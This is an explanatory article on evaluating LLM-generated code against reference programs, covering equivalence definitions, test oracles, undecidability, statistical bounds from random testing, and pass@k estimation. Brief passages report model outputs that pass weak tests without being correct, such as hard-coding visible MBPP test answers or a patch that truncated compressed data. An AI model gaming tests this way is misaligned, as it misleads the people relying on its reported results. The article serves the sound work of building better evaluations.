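# Judging whether model-generated code behaves like a reference program: tests, symbolic execution and equivalence checking

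## What it means for generated code to behave like a reference

When a large language model writes a program from a description in ordinary language, somebody has to decide whether the program works. In research on code generation, this usually involves a task description, a reference program that counts as a correct solution, a candidate program written by the model, and a verdict on the candidate. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of 164 small Python tasks, each with a reference solution. SWE-bench Verified works at the scale of whole code repositories, with 500 issues from real software projects. The reference for each issue, often called the "gold patch", is the change the project's developers made to fix it. The same decision comes up outside benchmarks, for example when a company has a model rewrite an old system in a newer language and the old system serves as the reference.

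An evaluator has to compare the behaviour of the two programs, because comparing their text is of little use. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that two pieces of code can look dramatically different and still do the same thing. Nearly identical programs can also produce different results, since one wrong character can be enough to change the output. The evaluator therefore needs a definition of behaviour.

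### Leap years

A function that tells whether a year is a leap year is small enough to check by eye and still easy to get wrong. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use it as the running example of their literature review. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 do not count unless they also divide by 400. Here is that rule in Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, with two wrong candidates:

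```python
def reference(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def candidate_a(year):      # omits the rule for 400
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

def candidate_b(year):      # adds a false exception for 4000
    return reference(year) and year % 4000 != 0
```

Suppose the evaluator tests the years 2019, 2020 and 1900.

| Year | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
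|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | False | False | False |
| 2020 | True | True | True |
| 1900 | False | False | False |
| 2000 | True | **False** | True |
| 4000 | True | **False** | **False** |

Both candidates pass all three tests. Candidate A is wrong on every multiple of 400, including 2000, so it gives 25 wrong answers for the years 1 to 10,000. Candidate B is wrong on only two years in that range, 4000 and 8000.

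### Functional equivalence

The usual definition is short. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they produce exactly the same output for any given input, as Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, put it. This leaves open which inputs count and what belongs to the output. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, make those choices explicit. Their definition has four ingredients: a set D of permitted inputs, a rule O that picks out the observable part of a program's behaviour, a list of assumptions about the environment (libraries, files, databases, clocks), and a policy on time-outs. With the environment and the time limit held fixed, reference R and candidate C are equivalent when

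O(R(x)) = O(C(x)) for every x in D.

The evaluator has to settle all four before comparing anything, since otherwise it would be easy to explain away an awkward difference afterwards.

The choice of D alone can decide the verdict. If the permitted inputs are the years 1 to 3999, candidate B is equivalent to the reference despite its false exception. If they are the years 1901 to 1999, candidate A is equivalent too. Programs may also differ on malformed input. Given the text "2020" instead of the number 2020, the Python reference above stops with a type error, while a candidate might convert the text to a number and return True. That difference shouldn't count against the candidate unless the task asked for the error.

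Researchers decide which inputs are valid in different ways. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions such as `assert n > 0` for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and discarded any generated input that broke them. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool that runs reference and candidate on automatically generated inputs, treats an input as valid if the reference finishes normally on it within the time limit, so nobody has to write conditions by hand. But if the task requires the program to raise an error on bad input, and the reference does so, the rule excludes those inputs and a candidate that mishandles them is not penalized.

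A program's observable behavior includes more than its return value. Kachroo and colleagues also list the exception it raises, changes to objects the caller passed in, changes to stored state, effects on the outside world such as writing files or sending network messages, and whether the program terminates. Each needs its own comparison rule. Floating-point numbers may need a tolerance, and exceptions may need to match in type but not in the wording of the message. Comparing only return values would miss the difference in one of their cases, from the web framework Django. The reference patch and the model's patch both return nothing, but after renaming a record they make different calls to clear a cache, and the model's version clears the cache only for the default database.

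Researchers differ on what counts as a program's behavior. In *Faultless*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) compare C functions produced by neural decompilers (models that reconstruct source code from compiled programs). They count return values, memory that the caller can reach, global variables and calls to other functions, but ignore the order of side effects. They treat a function that prints "a" and then "b" as equivalent to one that prints "b" and then "a". The same two functions differ under the default rules of Kachroo and colleagues, where order matters unless otherwise specified. Dramko and colleagues ignore order because they see each function without the code it calls, and they could prove very little if they had to assume that every call might affect every other. By contrast, *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) compares all the variables still in use when the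 programs end, including ones that no outside caller could see.

Anyone defining equivalence must also decide how to treat inputs on which a program never terminates. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full equivalence, where both programs terminate on the same inputs with the same results, from partial equivalence, where they must agree only on inputs for which the original terminates. In practice, an evaluator who runs the programs has to set a time limit, and so cannot tell a correct but very slow candidate from one that never stops.

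### Test suites and oracles

A test suite is a finite set of inputs, each with a check on the result. The test oracle is whatever performs the check. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects an observed run of a program. The function may be partial, meaning it is undefined for some runs.

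For the leap-year tests, the oracle could be a stored answer ("1900: False") or the reference itself, which the evaluator runs on the same year as the candidate. Running the reference lets the evaluator use as many inputs as time allows, because nobody needs to work out the right answers beforehand. Mughal and Bilal argue that trust in any oracle depends on what one could cite to defend its verdict. For reference programs they stress independence, because agreement with a separately developed program is better evidence than agreement among several programs from one model, which may share a mistake.

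Some tasks have more than one right answer, such as "find two numbers in this list that add up to ten". Comparing a candidate's output with a stored answer or with the reference's output can fail a correct candidate that returns a different pair. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark on writing formal specifications, has this problem, so it measures code generation only on the 489 of its problems where each input has a single correct output. The alternative is a third kind of oracle, a checking program that accepts any valid pair.

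### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a wrong candidate that the evaluator judges correct. Candidate A is one when the tests are 2019, 2020 and 1900. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of successes reported by coding benchmarks, describes a real case. The official test for a task involving compressed snapshots checked only that one snapshot was smaller than another. The model's patch passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which left an invalid compressed file.

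A false rejection is a correct candidate that the evaluator judges wrong. If the leap-year tests had stored "True" as the expected result for 1900, every correct program would fail. Mistakes like this are common when models write the tests. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), suites from language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, and about seven in ten of the suites contained wrong expectations. Those suites were also good at rejecting wrong code, but so is any suite that rejects nearly everything. Running each suite on programs already known to be correct, before trusting it, exposes much of the problem.

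Many papers on this topic use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", and the reader has to check what "positive" means in each one. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a false positive is buggy code that the reviewer accepts. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), it is the opposite error, a passing test that the oracle reports as failed.

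### Soundness, completeness and cost

Two words from logic describe methods that avoid one error or the other entirely. For the verdict "equivalent":

- A method is **sound** if "equivalent" is never mistaken: whenever the method gives that verdict, the programs are equivalent. It makes no false acceptances.
- A method is **complete** if it recognises every equivalent pair as equivalent. It makes no false rejections.

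Barr and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" in the same way for test oracles, judging them against an imaginary oracle that is always right. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a method that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. No method can have both for all programs, because equivalence is undecidable in general.

The leap-year tests are complete but unsound. If the expected answers come from the reference, no equivalent candidate can fail them, but candidates A and B also pass without being equivalent. *Faultless* is designed to be sound but is incomplete. It answers either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", and the second answer covers both real differences and equivalent pairs that the tool could not prove. Dramko and colleagues concede that gaps in their implementation can let through a wrong "equivalent", so "sound" describes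 the design better than it describes every run of the tool. A method can also decline to answer. The system of Kachroo and colleagues returns "unclear" when its evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and whoever uses the result decides whether to count that as a rejection.

Work on bug-finding often swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Smaragdakis explains why in *From Soundiness to Soundness*: an analysis is sound if what it claims is true, and different tools make different claims. For a verifier, the claim is that no errors exist, so a sound one misses none. For a bug detector, the claim is that the errors it reports are real, so a sound one raises no false alarms. A tool that reports a difference only after observing two programs disagree is therefore a sound bug detector, but as a judge of equivalence it is complete and probably unsound. Usage varies even within bug-finding.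 In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues use "soundness" to mean detecting all errors of a given class.

Xie and colleagues also argue that soundness can't be judged without considering the computation it requires and the time people spend on spurious warnings. Checking generated code takes machine time, human labour and money, chiefly for calls to commercial models. Labour can be the largest of the three. To produce SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers screened the tasks of an earlier benchmark by hand. Machine time varies enormously. *Faultless* finishes 90.1% of its checks on one realistic set of functions in under a second, whereas Yao and colleagues need a long session with an AI agent, including repeated builds and test runs, for each candidate they audit in full. A variant of their method audits a random sample of candidates and reuses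 the resulting tests on the others for the same task. On three benchmarks it found 72.4% of the failures at 15.4% of the cost, a trade-off many evaluators would accept.

### What a match with the reference leaves open

"Is this code correct?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the code behaves like the reference, whether the reference is right, and whether the task description specifies only one behaviour.

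Code that matches a reference is only as correct as the reference. If candidate A's code had been the reference, a correct program would fail the comparison on 2000. Such errors do occur in references. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's own solutions. Charalambous and colleagues describe a weaker relation, conditional equivalence, which allows for a faulty original by requiring the new program to agree with the old one only where the old one already satisfied some stated property. This helps when someone can state that property.

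A task description can leave the correct behavior open. Given "return True for leap years", the reference returns False for 1500, but 1500 was a leap year under the Julian calendar, which was in force before the Gregorian calendar was introduced in 1582. A candidate that switches calendars at 1582 therefore differs from the reference without violating the description. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gives similar cases, such as a request for the volume of a sphere that doesn't specify how to handle negative radii, or one for the smallest number in a list that doesn't specify whether the program may reorder the list. Mitsui took 40 tasks, each with one such open point and two reference programs that resolve it differently, and had three models write 600 test suites from the descriptions. In 42.7% of the suites, no test distinguished the two readings. *Underspecification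 does not imply Incoherence* (2026) separates ambiguous descriptions from incomplete and self-contradictory ones. Even a careful description may not produce agreement, because engineers may differ on what the right result is, as *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes.

According to Yao and colleagues, the tests in a well-formed task check a subset of the behaviour that the description requires, and that behaviour is in turn a subset of what the reference does. Tests can therefore accept a wrong candidate if it violates a requirement they don't check. The reference also reflects incidental choices by whoever wrote it, and it is unfair to fail a candidate for departing from those. In one task, for example, the reference accepts output file names that contain a colon, which the description does not clearly ask for. Yao and colleagues treat this as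 a defect of the description and do not hold it against the candidates. They write new tests from the description, keep only those that the reference passes, and fail a candidate only if it violates something the description asks for. By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 candidates that had passed their benchmarks (34.4%) were wrong.

Kachroo and colleagues asked the narrower question. They ran 331 patches that had passed all their tests on SWE-bench Verified and found that 94 (28.4%) behave differently from the reference patch on some input. The two percentages are similar but measure different things, and Kachroo and colleagues say that a difference from the reference does not by itself show that a patch fails the task. Yao and colleagues report that PatchDiff, an earlier project that looked for such differences, could confirm as incorrect only 28.6% of the differing patches it reviewed and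 could not judge most of the others.

### Kinds of evidence

An evaluator can look for the mistakes in candidates A and B in several ways. A fixed test suite is quick to run and catches the mistakes its author thought of. A generator can supply thousands more years, with the reference as oracle, but the result depends on whether 2000 or 4000 is among them. Symbolic execution treats the year as an unknown and uses a solver on the resulting conditions, which can find 4000 without trying the years before it. If the solver shows that the programs differ on no year, the evaluator has a proof of equivalence, though sometimes only up to a bound on the input size or the number of loop iterations. An expert or another language model can also read the two programs and judge whether they match. A good reader would spot the missing rule for 400 in seconds, but a similar omission is much harder to see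 in a patch that changes a dozen files.

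## What no method can do, and what a finite number of tests can show

No algorithm can correctly decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs. The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so either prediction would be wrong.

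### Why equivalence is undecidable

Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker and wanted to know whether a program `p` halts on an input `i`. They could write two functions:

```python
def zero(n):
    return 0

def p_then_zero(n):
    run(p, i)        # runs p on i, ignoring its result and any error
    return 0
```

1. If `p` halts on `i`, `p_then_zero` returns 0 for every `n`, so the two functions are equivalent.
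2. If `p` runs forever on `i`, `p_then_zero` never returns anything, so they are not equivalent.
3. The checker's verdict therefore settles whether `p` halts on `i`. Since no algorithm can do that for every `p` and `i`, the checker cannot exist.

Programs that run forever are not the only source of the trouble. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) calls equivalence undecidable "when programs may not halt", but it is also undecidable for programs that always halt, provided there is no limit on the size of the input. Here is a function that always finishes:

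```python
def alarm(n):        # runs p on i for at most n steps
    return 1 if halts_within(p, i, n) else 0
```

It matches `zero` on every `n` exactly when `p` never halts on `i`. Comparing the two functions on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal a difference if there is one. If there is none, the search runs forever and never shows that the functions are equivalent.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, generalises the result. No algorithm can decide which programs have a property if that property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't. "Behaves like the leap-year reference" is such a property, so even a checker built for that one reference must give a wrong answer, or none, for some candidates.

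Despite these limits, an evaluator may still be able to determine whether two particular programs are equivalent, or at least make a good guess. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), frontier language models came close to specialised analysers at predicting whether programs terminate, but were much weaker at constructing valid proofs of their answers.

### Every finite suite accepts some wrong program

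The three leap-year tests from the previous section used 2019, 2020 and 1900. The one-line program `return year == 2020` passes all three but is wrong for 2,424 of the years from 1 to 10,000. Even a suite that tests every one of those years would pass `reference(year) or year == 10001`, which is wrong only for 10001. A wrong program like this exists whenever the suite omits a permitted input. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out more generally in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and disagree elsewhere.

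Candidate B, which matches the reference except for a false exception for multiples of 4000, has this form. Someone who derives tests from the reference's code alone has no reason to try 4000. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) therefore uses tests generated from both programs. The candidate must pass the tests generated from the reference, and the reference must pass those generated from the candidate. A generator designed to exercise each condition in B's code would produce a test with a multiple of 4000.

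### When passing tests would amount to a proof

In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that the right tests can show the absence of bugs, although Edsger Dijkstra had remarked in 1972 that testing can show their presence but never their absence. They considered test criteria, which are rules for which sets of inputs count as a thorough test. A criterion is reliable for a program if the program passes either every set that satisfies it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those sets exposes it.

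If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that meets it proves the program correct. If the program were wrong on any input, it would fail at least one such set, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail all of them, including the one it passed, because the criterion is reliable.

It is difficult to know that both properties hold. Suppose the criterion for leap years requires at least one year from each of four groups: not divisible by 4, divisible by 4 but not 100, divisible by 100 but not 400, and divisible by 400. Candidate A, which omits the rule for 400, fails every such set. Candidate B, which has an incorrect exception for 4000, passes 2019, 2020, 1900 and 2000 but fails if 4000 replaces 2000, so the criterion isn't reliable for B. An evaluator who doesn't suspect the exception cannot know this. Even running every statement, branch and path is not enough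 for some very restricted classes of programs, according to *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980).

Weyuker and Ostrand later pointed out that a criterion always has at least one of the two properties for a given program (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*). A criterion that never exposes an error in a program is reliable for it, because the program passes every test set that satisfies the criterion.

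Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no algorithm can generate a sufficient test set for every program. A sufficient set always exists, because one failing input is enough for a wrong program and any set will do for a correct one. But an algorithm that always found one would let the evaluator decide whether two programs that always halt are equivalent, by running the candidate and the reference on the set and comparing the results, and the `alarm` function shows that no algorithm can decide this.

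An evaluator must assume something about the program to draw a conclusion about all inputs from finitely many tests. Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the inputs into groups on which the program is either always right or always wrong, so that one test per group is enough. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) calls this assumption a uniformity hypothesis and treats testing as a special case of proof, in which someone proves that the tests are sufficient and a machine runs them.

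For leap years, reading the code shows that a finite number of tests is enough. The reference and candidate A use only the year's remainders when divided by 4, 100 and 400, so their results repeat every 400 years. Comparing them on any 400 consecutive years therefore shows whether they agree for every integer. Candidate B also uses the remainder when divided by 4,000, so comparing it with the reference requires 4,000 consecutive years.

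In the early 1980s, Weyuker and, almost simultaneously, Budd and Angluin tried an approach from machine learning. They considered a test set adequate if a learning algorithm could reconstruct the program's behavior from the tests' inputs and outputs. The evaluator must then check that the reconstruction is equivalent to the program, which is the original problem. Weyuker suggested comparing the two on a second, random test set. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues object in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) that there is no reason to trust the second set more than the first.

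Limiting which programs the candidate could be also helps. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite number of tests suffices if both programs belong to a known finite set. If the candidate could only be the reference, A or B, a single test on 4000 would be enough. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) describes a similar limit for machines that move between a fixed number of states. Without a limit on its states, an implementation can match the specification through the longest test and then deviate. If it has at most m states, a finite suite can catch every error, but nothing guarantees that code from a language model stays within such a limit.

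### What random tests show

Random tests support a weaker conclusion, about how often a candidate is wrong. Let p be the probability that candidate and reference differ on an input drawn from some chosen distribution. The probability that n independent draws all miss the difference is

(1 − p)^n.

Suppose the evaluator has run n tests and found no difference. If p were large, this result would have been unlikely. Setting its probability to 5% gives the largest p still compatible with it at 95% confidence:

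p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a difference, the failure rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who report no complications in series of more than 30 patients.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, under which a candidate with a failure rate above 3/n passes all n tests less than one time in twenty. The probability that a candidate that passed has a low failure rate also depends on how often the model produces bad candidates.

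For years drawn evenly from 1 to 10,000, candidate A errs on 25 (p = 0.0025) and candidate B on 2 (p = 0.0002).

| Random tests | Upper bound on failure rate if all pass | Chance of catching A | Chance of catching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 92% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A 95% chance of catching A takes about 1,200 random tests. The same chance of catching B takes about 15,000, which is more than the number of years, because random draws repeat. After 10,000 draws, about 37% of the years are still untested. A loop over all 10,000 years would find both mistakes with certainty in milliseconds.

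*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors* uses the same formula and argues that hundreds of random tests are enough in practice, because most real defects, including mishandled edge cases, affect a sizable share of inputs. However, Candidate A makes a plausible edge-case mistake, and tests on 300 random years would miss it 47% of the time.

Choosing better inputs can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the evaluator draws only from years divisible by 100, A is wrong on a quarter of them and B on 2%, so a 95% chance of detection takes 11 tests for A and 149 for B. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) likewise advises programmers dealing with rare bugs to find a targeted test that fails more often. With this restricted sampling, the 3/n bound applies only to years divisible by 100, because it always concerns the distribution that the evaluator sampled.

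That distribution may have little to do with how people use the program. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) distinguishes the chance that an input generator hits a bug from the share of users who will encounter it. If one in fifty dates that users enter falls in 2000, candidate A fails on at least 2% of their inputs, eight times its failure rate on evenly drawn years. Some inputs are also hard to generate at all. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient generator can cover all logical formulas that have no solution, which anyone testing a solver would want as inputs.

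The draws must also be independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a case where AI agents never broke a certain rule on 114 tasks, with several runs per task. Counting tasks gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate. Counting every run would give 0.66%, which is too low because runs of the same task are not independent. A thousand test inputs made by slightly altering ten originals are not independent either.

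Choosing among many candidates weakens the bound further, because one of them may pass by luck. Chan and Cotterell give a version that allows for this. If the evaluator assigns each possible program a prior probability π before drawing the tests, then with 95% confidence every program that passes all n has a failure rate of at most

(ln(1/π) + ln 20) / n.

With one candidate fixed in advance, π is 1 and the bound is again 3/n. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates it is about 10/n.

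Very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. At that rate, observing a single failure would take over a million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with ten thousand copies. A small function runs in far less time than a ten-hour mission, but if it is wrong on only one 64-bit integer, random testing at a billion tests per second would still need about 1,750 years for a 95% chance of detecting the error.

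### Where equivalence is decidable

If the set of permitted inputs is finite and both programs always halt, trying every input decides whether they are equivalent. At a billion tests per second, this takes about four seconds for a function of one 32-bit integer and about 10^22 years for a function of two 64-bit integers. For some kinds of program, other methods avoid trying every input.

Combinational circuits, which have a fixed number of input wires and no memory, are a standard case. An engineer connects both circuits to the same inputs, adds a gate that outputs 1 when their results differ, and has a solver search for an input that produces 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. It is easy to check whether the circuits differ on a given input, but the equivalence problem is coNP-complete, so a method that was fast on every pair of circuits would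 imply that P = NP.

Loop-free code on fixed-width integers reduces to the same problem, because each addition, comparison or remainder can be written as a small circuit. For candidate B, the solver looks for a year that is divisible by 4000 and for which the reference returns True. It finds 4000. If the permitted years end at 3999, it instead proves that no such year exists, so candidate B and the reference are equivalent on that range.

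Regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, accept inputs of any length, yet their equivalence is decidable. A checker converts each expression into a machine with finitely many states, then searches the pairs of states that the two machines can reach by reading the same text. If one machine accepts a text that the other rejects, the expressions differ. There are finitely many pairs, so the search ends, but the conversion can produce exponentially many states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the expressions, but no known method is fast in every case. Many programming languages add backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier text and make equivalence undecidable.

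Simple database queries combine tables and select rows by requiring certain values to be equal. If duplicate rows don't matter, two such queries are equivalent exactly when each can be mapped onto the other in a way that preserves its tables and conditions. Deciding whether these mappings exist is NP-complete, but queries are often short enough that this doesn't matter. Once queries can also express negation, such as "customers with no orders", equivalence is undecidable in general. No algorithm can even decide whether such a query returns nothing on every database.

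### Bounded equivalence

Most real programs fall outside these classes, so evaluators usually prove equivalence only up to a limit. They restrict the length of a list, the number of loop iterations or the number of rows in a database table, and a solver then covers every input within the limit. For example, a loop that runs at most five times can be written out as five copies of its body, which leaves loop-free code.

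Suppose the reference adds up a list of numbers and the candidate adds up only the first eight. If the evaluator limits lists to five numbers, the solver proves that the two programs agree. For 32-bit integers, the proof covers about 10^48 different lists, far more than anyone could test. But the candidate is still wrong on most lists of nine numbers, because the verdict is sound only for the smaller set of inputs that the evaluator chose.

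Raising the limit usually makes the check take much more computation. Occasionally someone can prove that a certain limit is enough. If two deterministic finite-state machines with m and n states differ, they differ on some text shorter than m + n symbols, so checking every text shorter than that shows whether they are equivalent. Without such a proof, evaluators assume that most mistakes show up on small inputs.

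## Fixed test suites and the pass@k score

Most published scores for code generation come from fixed test suites. Each benchmark runs every model's programs against the same tests. These suites became standard only around 2021. Before then, researchers mostly compared the text of a generated program with that of the reference.

### From text similarity to execution

The strictest textual measure is exact match, which accepts a candidate only if it is identical to the reference. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, gives partial credit. It measures how many of the candidate's short sequences of tokens (words, numbers and symbols) also occur in the reference, and it penalises candidates that are too short. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) lists nine code-generation papers from 2016 to 2020, eight of which used BLEU.

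Candidate A, which wrongly classifies 2000 as a non-leap year, scores very high on this kind of measure. All 12 tokens in its return line occur in the reference, as do 10 of its 11 pairs of neighbouring tokens. A correct candidate could call Python's built-in library function with `return calendar.isleap(year)`, but only 4 of that line's 7 tokens and 1 of its 6 pairs occur in the reference.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to adapt BLEU to code:

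CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted BLEU + γ · syntax match + δ · data-flow match

The weighted part gives more weight to keywords such as `return`. The syntax match compares the programs' grammatical structure and ignores names. The data-flow match compares where each variable gets its value. Ren and colleagues use a function that averages a list to show why they added the data-flow match. Changing the function's final line from `return y` to `return x` makes it wrong, yet it still scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax. The data-flow score falls, but with four equal weights it can lower the total by at most 25 points.

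Ren and colleagues objected to running the code instead, because this needs a separate set-up for each programming language, along with compilers and computing power. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues had already taken that approach in *SPoC* (2019), where they translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ and judged the programs with test cases.

The comparison most often associated with the change is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the July 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval and Codex, an early model for writing Python. It plots the BLEU scores of Codex's right and wrong solutions to HumanEval tasks separately. In the four randomly chosen tasks shown, the two distributions overlap heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Solutions counted as right if they passed the tests, so a few may have had undetected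 bugs. Each wrong solution had failed a test that the reference passes, so it was definitely not equivalent to the reference.

Two months earlier, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found that BLEU could rank models in the wrong order. On two of their three difficulty levels, a small version of GPT-2 had a higher BLEU score than the much larger GPT-Neo, which solved almost three times as many problems overall.

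Evtikhiev and colleagues later compared six similarity scores, including CodeBLEU, with the grades that programmers gave to the same code. On short Python snippets, a difference of less than 5 points on any of the six scores did not reliably show which of two models the programmers preferred. The researchers still expected people to keep using similarity scores, because tests need a carefully built dataset for each new setting. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) also notes that execution can only be used to judge code that runs.

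### How a test harness works

A test harness is the software that runs candidates against the tests and records the results. For HumanEval, the process goes roughly like this:

1. **Sample.** The harness gives the model a function's name, its parameters and a short description, and requests one or more programs. Chen and colleagues took 200 per task.
2. **Extract the code.** Codex simply continued the text it was given, so the harness cut its output at the first new line starting with `def`, `class`, `print` or a few similar words. Chat models often wrap the code in an explanation, and the harness then has to find the code block. If it cuts in the wrong place, a correct program fails.
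3. **Run it in a sandbox.** Generated code might delete files or contact other machines, so the harness runs it in an isolated environment. Chen and colleagues also blocked network connections. A time limit stops programs that would run forever.
4. **Compare.** Each test calls the function and checks the result, as in `assert candidate(1900) == False`. Many APPS problems instead require a whole program, and the harness compares what it prints with a stored answer.
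5. **Count.** The candidate passes if it passes every test.

Giving partial credit for each test can reward useless programs, even though it sounds fairer than all-or-nothing scoring. On the leap-year tests for 2019, 2020 and 1900, a function that always returns False passes two out of three. In Hendrycks and colleagues' APPS results, GPT-Neo passed an average of 10.15% of the tests per problem but passed all of them on only 1.12% of the problems.

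### What a pass establishes

A pass shows only that the candidate gave the expected results on the stored inputs, on one machine and within the time limit. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per task on average. Even if eight tests were drawn at random, passing all of them would only put the failure rate below about 31% with 95% confidence. HumanEval's tests were written by hand, so even that bound doesn't apply, and the number of tests doesn't show how well they were chosen.

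Hendrycks and colleagues took APPS problems with very few tests and checked how often the programs that passed were incorrect. GPT-Neo had passed 12 problems with two tests each, and 8 of those solutions were incorrect. For problems with three tests, 1 of the 6 passing solutions was incorrect. Some of these problems only have the answers "YES" and "NO", so a guess passes two tests a quarter of the time. The paper gives the false-positive rate as under 1% because it divides the 8 errors by nearly 900 two-test problems, most of which the model failed. Someone who wants to use a program that passed needs the error rate among passing programs, which is 8 out of 12 for the two-test problems. That rate would be lower for a better model.

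Tests that the model can see are even weaker evidence. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MBPP benchmark, in which each problem has three tests and the prompt includes all three. A program could pass by returning the three expected answers. Austin and colleagues ran solutions on additional tests and found that this happened, but rarely.

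### The pass@k score

Models produce different programs on different attempts, so a score must be defined for a given number of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues credit Kulal and colleagues with the measure.

If a single sample passes a given task with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, so pass@k has to be estimated. The simplest method, generating k samples and recording whether any passed, gives a noisy score because each task contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of samples, n, count the c samples that pass, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples from the n that include at least one pass.

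There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n. A group with no pass must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. So the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, every group includes a pass and the estimate is 1.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions. Any particular group of k is just k independent samples from the model, so it contains no pass with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of groups without a pass is an average over groups that all have this same probability, so its expected value is (1 − p)^k too. Chen and colleagues prove this by adding up the possible values of c, weighted by their probabilities:

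Σ [C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c)
= (1 − p)^k · Σ C(n − k, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − k − c)
= (1 − p)^k

The sum in the second line is 1, because it adds the probabilities of every possible number of passes among n − k samples.

Suppose 3 out of 10 samples pass and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

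The five samples should be drawn from the ten without putting any back, so each failure drawn leaves fewer behind. The chance that all five fail is then 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083. Putting the observed pass rate straight into the first formula treats each sample as if it were put back after being drawn, so the same failure can come up twice. This raises the chance of five failures to 0.7^5 = 0.168 and gives a score of 1 − (1 − 3/10)^5 = 0.832.

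The naive answer can look like the right one here. If p really is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832. But the evaluator sees only c, which varies from one set of ten samples to the next:

| Passes out of 10 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.922 |

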